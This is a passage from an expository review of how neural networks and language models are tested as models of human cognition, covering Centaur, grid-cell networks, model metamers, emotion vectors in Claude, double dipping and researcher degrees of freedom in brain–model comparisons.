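|---|---|---|
| Roughened a silhouette's contour, or kept the contour and rearranged the parts | Cope better with the rough contour | Cope better with the rearranged parts |
| Moved one line in a learned figure from above its neighbour to below it | Rarely mistake it for the original | Often mistake it for the original |
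| Surrounded a hard-to-see target and its frame with more frames | See the target better | Standard networks don't show the improvement |

Bowers and colleagues conclude that these networks "account for almost no findings reported in psychology". They want researchers to use what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in some relevant way.

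Bowers and colleagues' claim of "almost no findings" is hard to verify because they chose which experiments to review rather than sampling them from the literature. But they can answer the most obvious objection, that the networks merely had the wrong training. In a 2022 study, Malhotra and colleagues first trained networks to favour shape, then taught them new objects that differed both in shape and in some simpler feature, such as the colour of one segment. The networks went back to relying on the simpler feature, even with 49 of their 50 layers frozen. People relied on shape and couldn't learn some of the simpler features.

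Larger training sets have made networks' mistakes somewhat more like people's, but the gap is still wide on some images. For pictures reduced to their edges, agreement between the errors of the ten leading models on Brain-Score and those of people was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The article drew many published replies. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept the diagnosis and add that the problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate, but they think different data and learning algorithms can fix it. Slagter (2023) also wants networks designed differently, because human perception is an active process that expectations guide from the top down, while most networks only process images from the bottom up. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend the networks as a general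 framework for psychology, with enough capacity to cover both cognition broadly and individual phenomena.

The dispute is partly about what a model is for. The older psychological models that Bowers and colleagues favour explain many experiments but can't process a photograph, so they can't be scored on a benchmark. Op de Beeck and Bracci are right that breadth is valuable, but it is not evidence of a shared mechanism. The controlled experiments should count for more than the benchmark on that question.

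### Images on which two models disagree

Geirhos's group had to guess that texture was the rival explanation. Golan and colleagues found a way to search for separating images without such a guess. Suppose the models recognise handwritten digits, and the aim is an image that model A takes for a 7 and model B for a 3. Each image gets the score

$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\},$$

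where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that model A assigns to the image containing a 7. For a clearly written 7, both models might assign 0.99 to "7" and 0.01 to "3", and the score is 0.01. If model A assigns 0.95 to "7" and 0.05 to "3", while model B assigns 0.10 to "7" and 0.90 to "3", the score is 0.90. Taking the smallest of the four numbers ensures that the score is high only when both models are confident and they contradict each other.

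The search starts from random noise. A program works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, adjusts all the pixels to raise it, and repeats this until the score stops rising. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75 and showed them to people. At least one of the models is wrong about each image whatever people see in it, and both are wrong if people see neither digit.

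In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 100 ordinary images and 720 of these images, which came from all 36 pairings of nine models. When both models in a pair had learned only to label images, they often detected different digits with high confidence in what looked to people like meaningless noise. The model that best predicted the ratings was a generative one, which learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. Yet on the ordinary digits alone, this model did worse than the label-trained ones, so a study using only those digits would have ranked the models differently.

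The second experiment tested seven models and 60 people on small photographs from ten categories. The best-performing model was a hybrid that had learned both to label images and to model what images look like. It had the same architecture as one of the ordinary classifiers, so its advantage over that classifier must come from how the researchers trained and ran it. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may also involve generative inference.

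The data do not fully support that suggestion. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment, and an ordinary classifier best predicted people's responses to ordinary photographs. A correct model should predict best on both kinds of image. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses the argument that merely predicting better than another model is too weak a standard of evidence. Controversial stimuli are much better at eliminating models than at confirming the one that remains. They also require every hypothesis to be a working model, which most theories in psychology are not.

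### Inputs that a network treats as the same

A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, because both produce the same response in the eye. Vision scientists call such physically different but indistinguishable stimuli metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

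Metamers exist because networks discard information. If a layer passes on only the sum of two pixels, its output is the same for (3, 5) and (8, 0), so every later layer also responds identically to both pairs. Networks have to discard some details, such as the angle of the light, to recognise an object under different conditions. If a network discards only what human vision also discards, people should recognise its metamers.

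To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a layer's activations for a natural image. They then changed the pixels of a random-noise image step by step until it produced nearly the same activations in that layer. They accepted the result only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of two randomly chosen natural images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original. People then sorted the images into 16 categories.

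Metamers from early layers usually looked like the original pictures. Those from the last layers often looked like noise, and people recognised them at close to the chance rate of one in 16. This happened with all ten standard vision networks tested, including the two that led a neural-prediction benchmark at the time. Two networks that recognise spoken words failed in the same way.

Training networks without labels didn't fix the problem, and neither did training them to rely less on texture, so this is a different fault from the one in the cat and elephant test. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images with tiny changes designed to fool it, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but they still recognised metamers from late layers much less well than natural images. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests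 that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and not required by the task.

Metamers that people cannot recognise make it harder to defend a claim that a layer represents objects as the visual system does, because the layer responds identically to two images that look completely different to a person. They do not undermine a claim only that the network predicts responses to photographs. Recognisable metamers would be much weaker evidence for a match than unrecognisable ones are against it, because a network that discarded no information would produce metamers that were copies of the originals.

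### Centaur's match with human choices

Most work on language models compares their choices, not their perception, with people's. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model. They added new weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the original ones, and trained these to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, contain more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Each record is a text that gives the instructions and then describes, trial by trial, what a participant saw and chose and what happened next.

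Binz and colleagues scored each model by the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a participant actually made, so lower scores are better. On data from held-out participants, Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64%), the original Llama 0.58 (about 56%) and a set of specialised cognitive models 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

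Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data, including one on logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out. In a study where participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial agent, Centaur was right about the people 64% of the time and about the agent only 35% of the time, much as the original participants had been. The psychologist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times that the model was "pretty impressive".

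The evidence from brain data is mixed. Centaur's activations were better than Llama's at predicting fMRI recordings of 94 people making choices. For recordings of people reading sentences, the correlation improved by only 0.007 on average (confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the improvement was not significant in any single layer. Training on choices seems to have improved the model's predictions of brain activity during a choice task and hardly changed them elsewhere.

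The comparison with the specialised models was also somewhat uneven, because Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur can pick up a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the text. Psychologists usually fit the specialised models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

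### Removing the task

Some of Centaur's critics suspected that it relied almost entirely on those habits. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could outperform the specialised models even without a description of the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition* (2025), Liu and Ding then tested three changes to the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with a command to always choose J.

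When its input contained only the choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. With no instructions, or with misleading ones, it beat them on all four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They acknowledged, however, that each change made its predictions worse.

The misleading instruction to choose J every time is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur predicts what a participant will do, and the text shows that participant choosing other letters as well as J. A human who read the instruction and then watched someone ignore it would also stop expecting J every time. Deleting the instructions has a similar weakness, because the description of each trial usually reveals what the task is.

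*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports a more thorough test, on 27 experiments. It used eight smaller models trained on the same data, not Centaur itself. The researchers measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{changed}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}},$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$. With two options, guessing gives 0.69. If the full text gives 0.50 and the text without instructions gives 0.53, then $R = 0.16/0.19$, or 0.84.

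Deleting the instructions did give that result on average. When the researchers instead kept the layout of each trial but replaced its content with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and cut the instructions to a list of options, $R$ fell to −0.12. With only the choices and that list, it was −0.26. These models clearly used what participants had seen and been told. Xie and Zhu's result held for the two sequential tasks that both studies included, but not on average.

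A negative $R$ means that the models did worse than guessing, so the vague text misled them as well as leaving out information. None of them had trained on such text. A model trained from the start on choices alone might do far better, and only that experiment would show how much of people's behaviour is predictable from their past choices. Still, the strong version of the shortcut claim, that these models ignore the task, is very hard to defend.

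### Predicting choices and producing them

Namazova and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that a rule can predict nearly all of a person's choices without reproducing the behaviour being studied. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines, and the better one becomes the worse one after 50 trials. The person plays the initially better machine 53 times, then notices the change and plays the other 47 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a player who followed that rule would never switch, and the experiment is about learning to switch.

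Researchers test a model by letting it play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the text. Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur and found human-like results. For example, on the "horizon task", which measures how much people explore when they have more turns left, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree.

Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task and found that Centaur failed to reproduce the effect of having more turns. On another task, similar to the slot machines, Centaur adapted only weakly when the odds reversed, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama adapted better, despite being worse at prediction. The comparison data for this second task came from a standard learning model rather than people, so the horizon task is better evidence. On the horizon task, one group measured total reward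 and exploration while the other measured the rate of good choices, and a model can match people on one measure but not on another.

Bowers's group tested Centaur well outside its training data, as O'Grady (2025) describes in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and the group could prompt it to output reaction times of one millisecond. The digit result is stronger evidence against Centaur as a model of human cognition, because a model of human memory should forget, whereas a language model has no reaction time of its own to report.

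Centaur's developers have answered mostly with new data. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced a dataset 3.5 times larger than Psych-101 and tested Centaur on experiments it had not trained on. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the same model had before training on Psych-101, by 0.28 standard deviations on average (standard error 0.10). The effect is small by convention, but it is good evidence against the charge that Centaur had only memorised its training experiments. The result doesn't address how Centaur behaves when it plays by itself.

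The same paper found that training a language model to be an assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting human behaviour, and that this decline is larger in newer models. Researchers therefore can't assume that a chatbot matches human behaviour as well as its base model does.

### From behaviour to internals

An experiment in Binz and colleagues' own paper shows how little a behavioural match reveals about mechanism. People chose between two products that four experts had rated. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule did not, and used them to improve the rule. The new rule was a weighted average of two rules of thumb, one that counts the positive ratings and one that gives most weight to the most reliable expert. This short formula matched people's choices as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion weights, scoring 71.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on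 a standard measure of fit where lower is better.

Like the four-in-a-row networks, Centaur helped by revealing where a simple theory went wrong, but it didn't explain people's choices. Binz and colleagues describe translating their model into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. Orr and colleagues doubt that Centaur will lead to such a theory. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), they call it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, which is to continue a story about a participant. In a memory experiment, for example, a person has to remember something, while Centaur has to predict what the person in the text will do.

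A network's behaviour is more informative about its internals when it differs from people's behaviour than when it matches. Centaur's recall of 256 digits, for example, would refute a claim that its internals include a short-term memory with human limits, and nobody would need to examine its activations. The match between Centaur's choices and people's gives little support to any claim about its internals, because its developers trained it to reproduce human choices and would have expected a match whatever mechanism it learned. An effect that the theory predicts and rival accounts don't would be stronger evidence, provided nobody had measured it in people when the network was trained.

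## Finding circularity: when the theory was put in by hand

Centaur's developers were open about training it on human choices, but the expected answer can also enter an experiment in less obvious places. In circular hand-coding, researchers build a theory's content into the targets, labels, stimuli or comparison matrices by hand, then count its reappearance as a finding.

Suppose a theory holds that information is conscious when a system can report it. A researcher labels a passage "conscious" if a language model later mentions it, trains a probe on these labels, and finds that the probe works on held-out passages. The probe only predicts what the model will mention. The word "conscious" came from the labelling rule, and the result would have been the same if the theory were false.

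### Where the theory can enter

| Place | What to look for in a paper | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | An output that resembles the finding and that the task doesn't need | Keep the task and change the target, then keep the target and remove the task |
| Stimuli | Examples that someone wrote or chose to display the theory's categories | Repeat the analysis on ordinary material |
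| Labels or theory matrix | A labelling rule taken from the theory itself | Add cases where the theory and a duller rule give different labels |
| Units or layers | Units chosen because they fit the theory, then shown as evidence for it | Choose them on some of the data and test them on the rest |
| Names of features | A psychological name based on a few striking examples | Predict from the name which new inputs will activate the feature, and count the errors |

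Each test changes something the researcher supplied and checks whether the finding changes too. For example, a hand-written matrix might put snakes, wolves and spiders in a "threat" group and chairs, cups and lamps in a "safe" group. Any network that separates animals from objects would match it. Adding rabbits and guns to the stimuli would show whether the network separates threats from safe things or only animals from objects.

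### Grid cells in trained networks

The best-documented dispute about a training target concerns grid cells, neurons in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex. A grid cell fires whenever a rat reaches any point of a triangular lattice covering the floor, so a map of its firing shows a regular hexagonal pattern. Many neuroscientists think grid cells serve path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements.

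Several groups trained recurrent networks to do path integration and reported that grid cells appeared. Recurrent networks carry activations forward from one moment to the next. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, lists among its highlights that networks trained this way develop hexagonal grid cells if their firing rates can't go below zero. This would be impressive because it would mean that the task explains the brain's solution.

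In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often grid cells emerge in networks trained to track their position. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, learning methods and targets. Each network received a starting point and a series of velocities in a simulated room 2.2 metres square, and had to output its position. They counted a network as tracking its position if its error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Most networks learned to track their position, but fewer than 10% of those possibly had grid cells. The search concentrated on settings that earlier papers had used to produce grids, so a broader search would probably have found a smaller share.

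Whether grids appeared depended mainly on what the network was trained to output. Networks trained to output plain coordinates did not develop grids. Other networks were trained to reproduce the activity of artificial place cells, units that each respond around one location, as certain neurons in the hippocampus do. Grids did not appear in these networks either when the units had a bell-shaped (Gaussian) response. Grids appeared almost only when each unit's response was a "difference of softmaxes", a narrow bump minus a wider one, which is positive near the centre and slightly negative in a ring around it.

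Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the earlier papers described a different target from the one in their code. The described target, a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, produced no grids when the group tried it. Someone who read only the methods sections could not have identified the target that produced the grids.

### How the target produces a lattice

Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different lengths, explains why this target works. Let $\sigma_E$ be the width of the narrow bump and $\sigma_I$ the width of the wide one, with both scaled to the same total. The strength of a wave of length $2\pi/k$ in the target is then proportional to

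$$F(k) = e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}.$$

For very long waves, both terms are close to 1 and cancel. For very short waves, both are close to 0. The target is therefore strongest at one length in between, where

$$k^2 = \frac{2\ln(\sigma_I^2/\sigma_E^2)}{\sigma_I^2-\sigma_E^2}.$$

With widths of 12 and 24 cm, this gives a wavelength of 78 cm. The target's power, $F^2$, is about three times as high at 78 cm as at 156 cm, and about nine times as high as at 39 cm. A network with limited capacity reproduces most of the target with waves about 78 cm long.

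These waves can run in any direction. Three of them at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular lattice, while two at right angles add up to a square one. If each wave varies between −1 and 1, the triangular sum ranges from −1.5 to 3 and the square sum from −2 to 2. The triangular pattern has high peaks and shallow troughs, so it suits units whose activations can't go below zero.

A single Gaussian has only the first term of $F$, which is largest at $k=0$, where there is no pattern. Two Gaussians of equal height also fail because the wide one has a larger total, so they don't cancel at $k=0$ and most of the power stays there.

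The formula also shows that doubling both widths doubles the wavelength. The researcher's choice of target therefore sets the grid's spacing, and the network doesn't predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where each network learned only one spacing. A rat has several groups of grid cells, called modules, whose spacings differ by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next.

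The clearest result came from changing the target while keeping the task. When the group gave the artificial place cells several fields each and a range of widths, as real place cells have, the networks tracked their position just as well but developed no grids. Sorscher's group had already run the opposite test, keeping the target but removing the task, and found that simple networks could develop grids when trained with no velocity signal, and so with no path to integrate.

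### The reply, the rebuttals and what survives

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, answered that grids appear robustly when their earlier theory predicts them and are absent when it predicts their absence. This is a fair defence against the charge that the result relied on a hidden trick, since their theory had included the shape of the target. But they also concede that path integration alone is not enough to produce grids.

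In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded that the theory is about waves in the target and doesn't include path integration. They also questioned whether it predicts results as exactly as Sorscher's group had suggested. Of 1,086 runs with difference-of-Gaussians targets close to the successful one, only one did as well as the difference of softmaxes. Two runs that differed from that run only in their random starting weights failed. Sorscher's group had released new code in which Gaussian targets produced square lattices, but Schaeffer's group found that these lattices depended on dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices without making the network worse at tracking its position.

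The targets also have to resemble something in the brain. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, compared them with place cells from 320 recording sessions. The theory requires the correlation between activity at two locations to depend only on the distance and direction between them. The real cells differed significantly from artificial ones built to meet this condition. That alone is weak evidence, because real neurons will always differ detectably from idealised ones in a large enough dataset. The difference is more serious because realistic variation removed the grids in the simulations with varied place cells. Published recordings of the voltage inside place cells also showed no sign of the negative ring.

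Dorrell and Whittington (2026) reviewed the whole dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They do not consider the need for particular parameters fatal, because the brain could use those parameters. They consider it a more serious problem that nobody has observed place cells with the required shape. They still conclude that grid cells serve path integration, partly because disrupting grid cells in animals impairs it, although they conceded to the journal's reviewers that they had overstated how specific this evidence is.

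Path integration does affect the grids in the trained networks. Without it, the special targets produce grids in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which nobody sees in rats. When the network must also integrate its path, the grids line up as they do in rats. The targets don't specify that alignment, so it is a real finding about the task. But in standard recurrent networks, units that respond in parallel bands seem to do the integrating, and the networks can track their position without their grid cells.

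Several later models produce grids without any difference-of-Gaussians target, and a few produce several modules. They usually combine path integration with limits on activity and a requirement that the code distinguish positions well. Some also require that, over a short range, distances between activations match distances on the floor. Dorrell and Whittington show that this requirement also favours waves of a single length, and that length depends on the range the researcher chooses. The newer models make more plausible assumptions than the old ones, but they therefore need the same check.

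### Assumptions that researchers declare and vary

Every model has something built in, and an assumption isn't circular merely because a researcher chose it. Older models of grid cells, called continuous attractor networks, are far more hand-coded than the trained networks. Researchers set the connections so that each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits more distant ones, which makes a lattice form, and nobody presents that lattice as a discovery. The evidence for these models comes from other predictions, such as that two grid cells keep the same relation to each other in every environment. Dorrell and Whittington also cite recent measurements of the connections between grid cells that match the pattern these models require.

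In the published reviews of Dorrell and Whittington's paper, an anonymous reviewer objects to adjusting a model until grid cells appear and then using their appearance to infer what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington reply that they never found sensitivity to parameters as damning as Schaeffer did, since it only means that a theory holds within a certain range. They are right about a claim such as "networks with this target form grids". A narrow range matters more for the original claim that path integration produces grids, because the result then depends on choices that have nothing to do with path integration.

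A paper handles a built-in assumption well if it states the assumption next to the claim and reports what happens without it. The remaining evidence should be something the assumption doesn't imply. In the trained networks, the grids' shared orientation is evidence of this kind, but the lattice and its spacing aren't.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Researchers can also introduce a theory after training, by searching a network for units that fit it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) used the term "double dipping" for selecting data and testing them on the same measurements. Vul and colleagues (2009) found this error in many brain-imaging studies of emotion and personality. More than half of the researchers who answered their survey had picked voxels that correlated strongly with a personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

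A simulation on pure noise shows how large the error can be. Fill a table with random activations for 1,000 units and 20 sentences, and give each sentence a random "emotion score". A unit's correlation with the scores is then typically about 0.23 in one direction or the other. Keep the ten units with the highest correlations, which will average about 0.57. Averaging the activations of these ten units cancels much of their separate noise, so the correlation of the average with the scores is higher still:

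$$R = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/m}} \approx 0.91,$$

where $r = 0.57$ is the typical correlation of a selected unit and $m = 10$ is the number of units. An ordinary significance test would give a p-value below one in a million. If the same ten units receive new random activations for 20 new sentences, the expected correlation is zero.

Splitting the data only after choosing the units doesn't solve the problem, because the test sentences have already influenced which units were available. The researcher has to set the test sentences aside first and choose the units, the layer and anything else from the remaining sentences. A good check is to shuffle the scores and repeat the whole analysis, including the selection. If the shuffled data also give correlations of about 0.9, the selection produced the result. (The number of different selections a researcher tried also matters.)

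Researchers can mistake noise for grid cells because a network may have thousands of units, and a few will look hexagonal by chance. Sorscher's group had itself argued that the hexagonal patterns in an influential 2018 network were no better than smoothed noise. Schaeffer's group used the same comparison and found that most networks with difference-of-Gaussians targets scored no higher than smoothed noise. A picture of a network's best-looking unit is therefore not evidence of grid cells unless the paper also gives the scores that the same search would find in noise.

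### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 organises emotions much as people do. They listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, 205,200 in all. They ran the stories through Claude and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They subtracted the average over all emotions from each of these averages to get one vector per emotion. They also removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text.

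The main dimension along which the 171 vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or how intense each emotion is. Both correlations used the 45 emotions that had also been rated in an older study. Pleasantness and arousal are the two main dimensions in a well-known psychological theory of emotion.

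This isn't circular in the way the grid targets were, because the researchers didn't specify in the analysis which emotions were pleasant or intense. But Claude both wrote the stories and read them, so the labels reflect its own idea of how a terrified or a serene character behaves. The researchers' check of ten stories for each of 30 emotions showed that the stories fitted their labels, but not that they were typical of how people write about emotions.

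*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) removed part of this circularity by having Claude write new stories and a different model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, read them. The correlations were 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for arousal. None of 5,000 random shuffles of the ratings matched these correlations, which rules out chance but not an explanation based on word statistics.

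To test that explanation, Hollowell averaged Gemma's static word embeddings, its fixed vectors for words, over the same stories. The averages contain no information about word order or context.

| Measure | Fixed word vectors | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dimension and pleasantness | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second dimension and arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
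| Agreement with the geometry of layer 31 | 0.88 | 1 |

Word choice alone therefore produces most of the geometry and a good part of the match with pleasantness. None of the 300 stories sampled named its own emotion, but a story about fear can contain many other telling words, such as "trembling". Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the geometry surprising, expected that simple word embeddings might show something similar, and treated the result as a sanity check. Their main claim is that the vectors influence what Claude does, and their evidence comes from changing its activations.

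Arousal seems to be the exception, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build it itself. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because it only tested whether arousal matched the second dimension. The fixed vectors could encode arousal in another direction, and earlier research cited in the same paper recovered human emotion ratings from fixed word vectors.

The arousal result also depends on the list of words. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second dimension in two out of three sets, so Hollowell did not count the result as replicated. A follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for pleasantness but 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. The match with pleasantness is therefore robust, though word choice explains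 a good part of it. Word choice explains less of the match with arousal, which is also less stable.

Researchers can check whether a probe has learned quirks of its stimuli by running it on ordinary text. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe on generated dialogues to detect a character's lasting emotional state, including emotions the character didn't express. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues and declined to treat it as a finding.

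The story-based vectors did better on this test. In Hollowell's replication, all 171 responded more strongly to their own stories than to ordinary text, and the passages that activated them most were generally emotional. The vectors' exact names were harder to justify. For 90 of the 171, the single strongest response in 47,274 documents was to a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Random directions responded most strongly to such uninformative tokens even more often, so the emotion vectors carry some information about content.

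Hollowell also compared the 20 strongest responses of each of 16 fear-related vectors. These 320 responses occurred at only 72 different places in the text, many of them descriptions of a racing heart. A vector named "terrified" may therefore detect fear in general. Its more specific name came from the word used in the prompt that generated its stories.

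## Counting the analysis choices

In Hollowell's replication, a language model matched human ratings of arousal with some lists of 27 emotion words but not with others, although no list was obviously better. Psychologists use the term researcher degrees of freedom for analysis choices like this one, which are left to the researcher and can change the result. Someone who tries many combinations of these choices and reports the best one can find a match where none exists, so a reader needs a rough idea of how many combinations there were.

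### From nine choices to 1,152 analyses

A comparison between a language model and fMRI recordings of people reading might involve these choices.

| Choice | Options a careful researcher could defend |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT2-XL or a newer model |
| Checkpoint (a saved stage of training) | The final weights or an earlier save |
| Layer | Any of 48 |
| Pooling over words | The last token's vector or the average over all tokens |
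| Brain region | Any of four language regions |
| Distance or similarity measure | RSA, CKA or a regression |
| Regression penalty | One value for all voxels or one for each |
| Data split | By passage or by story |
| Exclusion rule | Keep every voxel or only those that respond reliably |

The layers, measures, poolings and regions alone give $48 \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 = 1{,}152$ analyses. Two options each for the model, the checkpoint and the exclusion rule would raise this to 9,216. If the model and the brain have nothing in common, a valid test at the 5% level gives a significant result one time in 20, so about 58 of the 1,152 analyses should be significant. A researcher could report one of the 58, leave out the rest, and probably think of a reason why that layer and region belong together.

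For $m$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m.$$

With 20 tests this is 64%, and with 1,152 it is practically 100%.

The results of real analyses are correlated, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and RSA and CKA are closely related, as The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out. This correlation makes at least one false positive less likely. For 20 one-sided tests with normally distributed results, the chance falls from 64% if the tests are independent to about 34% if every pair of results correlates at 0.5, 14% at 0.9, and 5% if all the tests always agree.

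The average number of false positives stays the same, but they come in clusters. If all 1,152 analyses always agreed, all of them would pass in one study out of 20 and none in the rest. Thirty significant layers in a row may therefore all come from a single chance result.

The number of possible analysis choices matters even when a researcher runs only one analysis. If the researcher chose a layer after looking at the data, and would have chosen another had the data looked different, the 5% error rate no longer holds. Gelman and Loken (2013) called this the "garden of forking paths" (cited in Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*).

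### Seventy teams and one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, measured how much experts' choices differ. They gave 70 teams the same fMRI recordings of 108 people making risky decisions and asked them to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. All but one of the teams had published fMRI research. No two teams analysed the data the same way.

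One hypothesis got a "yes" from 84.3% of the teams, three got a "yes" from 5.7%, and the other five got a "yes" from between 21.4% and 37.1%. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. For each hypothesis, at least four teams found a significant result, so anyone determined to confirm it could have copied a working laboratory's method.

The teams agreed more closely before they reduced their results to a yes or no. Many produced similar maps of how strongly each part of the brain responded, and combining the maps across teams showed significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. The equivalent for a network comparison is to publish the score of every layer and region, not just those that passed a threshold.

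Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that ran opposite to most of the others, and four of them had used a statistical model that didn't separate the effect of possible winnings from general activity during the task. But mistakes don't seem to be the main cause of such differences. When 71 teams analysed the same social-science data, neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained why their results varied, according to *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*.

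In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues had at least five independent analysts check one claim from each of 100 published studies. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (2026), a summary on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, reports that 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion and 2% found the opposite, but only 34% came close to the original effect size. Claims about the size of an effect therefore seem more sensitive to analysis choices than claims about its direction. This is a problem for brain scores, because researchers often rank models by small differences in size.

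### When the similarity measure decides the result

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on networks trained to be alike or different in known ways. In one test, the training data included a hint about the correct label. The hint was reliable for some groups of networks and random for others. A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more alike than two from different groups.

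No measure did best for every type of network. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and eleventh for networks that process graphs. In the giveaway test, RSA and CKA both separated the groups perfectly for one image network, scoring 1.00, but scored only 0.47 and 0.38 for the language model BERT. How the analyst prepared the data also mattered. Two of the measures differ only in whether the analyst first scales both systems to the same overall size, but one scored 0.49 and the other 0.86 at telling apart BERT models that had learned from different proportions of random labels.

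Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, asked what a high similarity score guarantees. They took random noise in place of a model's activations and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. As they did so, they tested whether a classifier could read task variables, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion, from the adjusted noise. On one dataset, the similarity score CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the noise still carried less of this information than the recordings did.

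The scores also had no common scale. Angular Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit another and measures how closely they then align. Its score had to reach about 0.5 on one dataset, and more than 0.8 on another, before most of the task information was present.

CKA can miss task information because it gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. Suppose that 90% of the variance in a recording lies along one direction and 10% along another, and that the smaller one carries the information the animal needs for its task. A model reproduces the larger direction perfectly and lacks the smaller one entirely. Its scores are

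$$\text{CKA} = \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.99, \qquad \text{angular Procrustes} = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.80.$$

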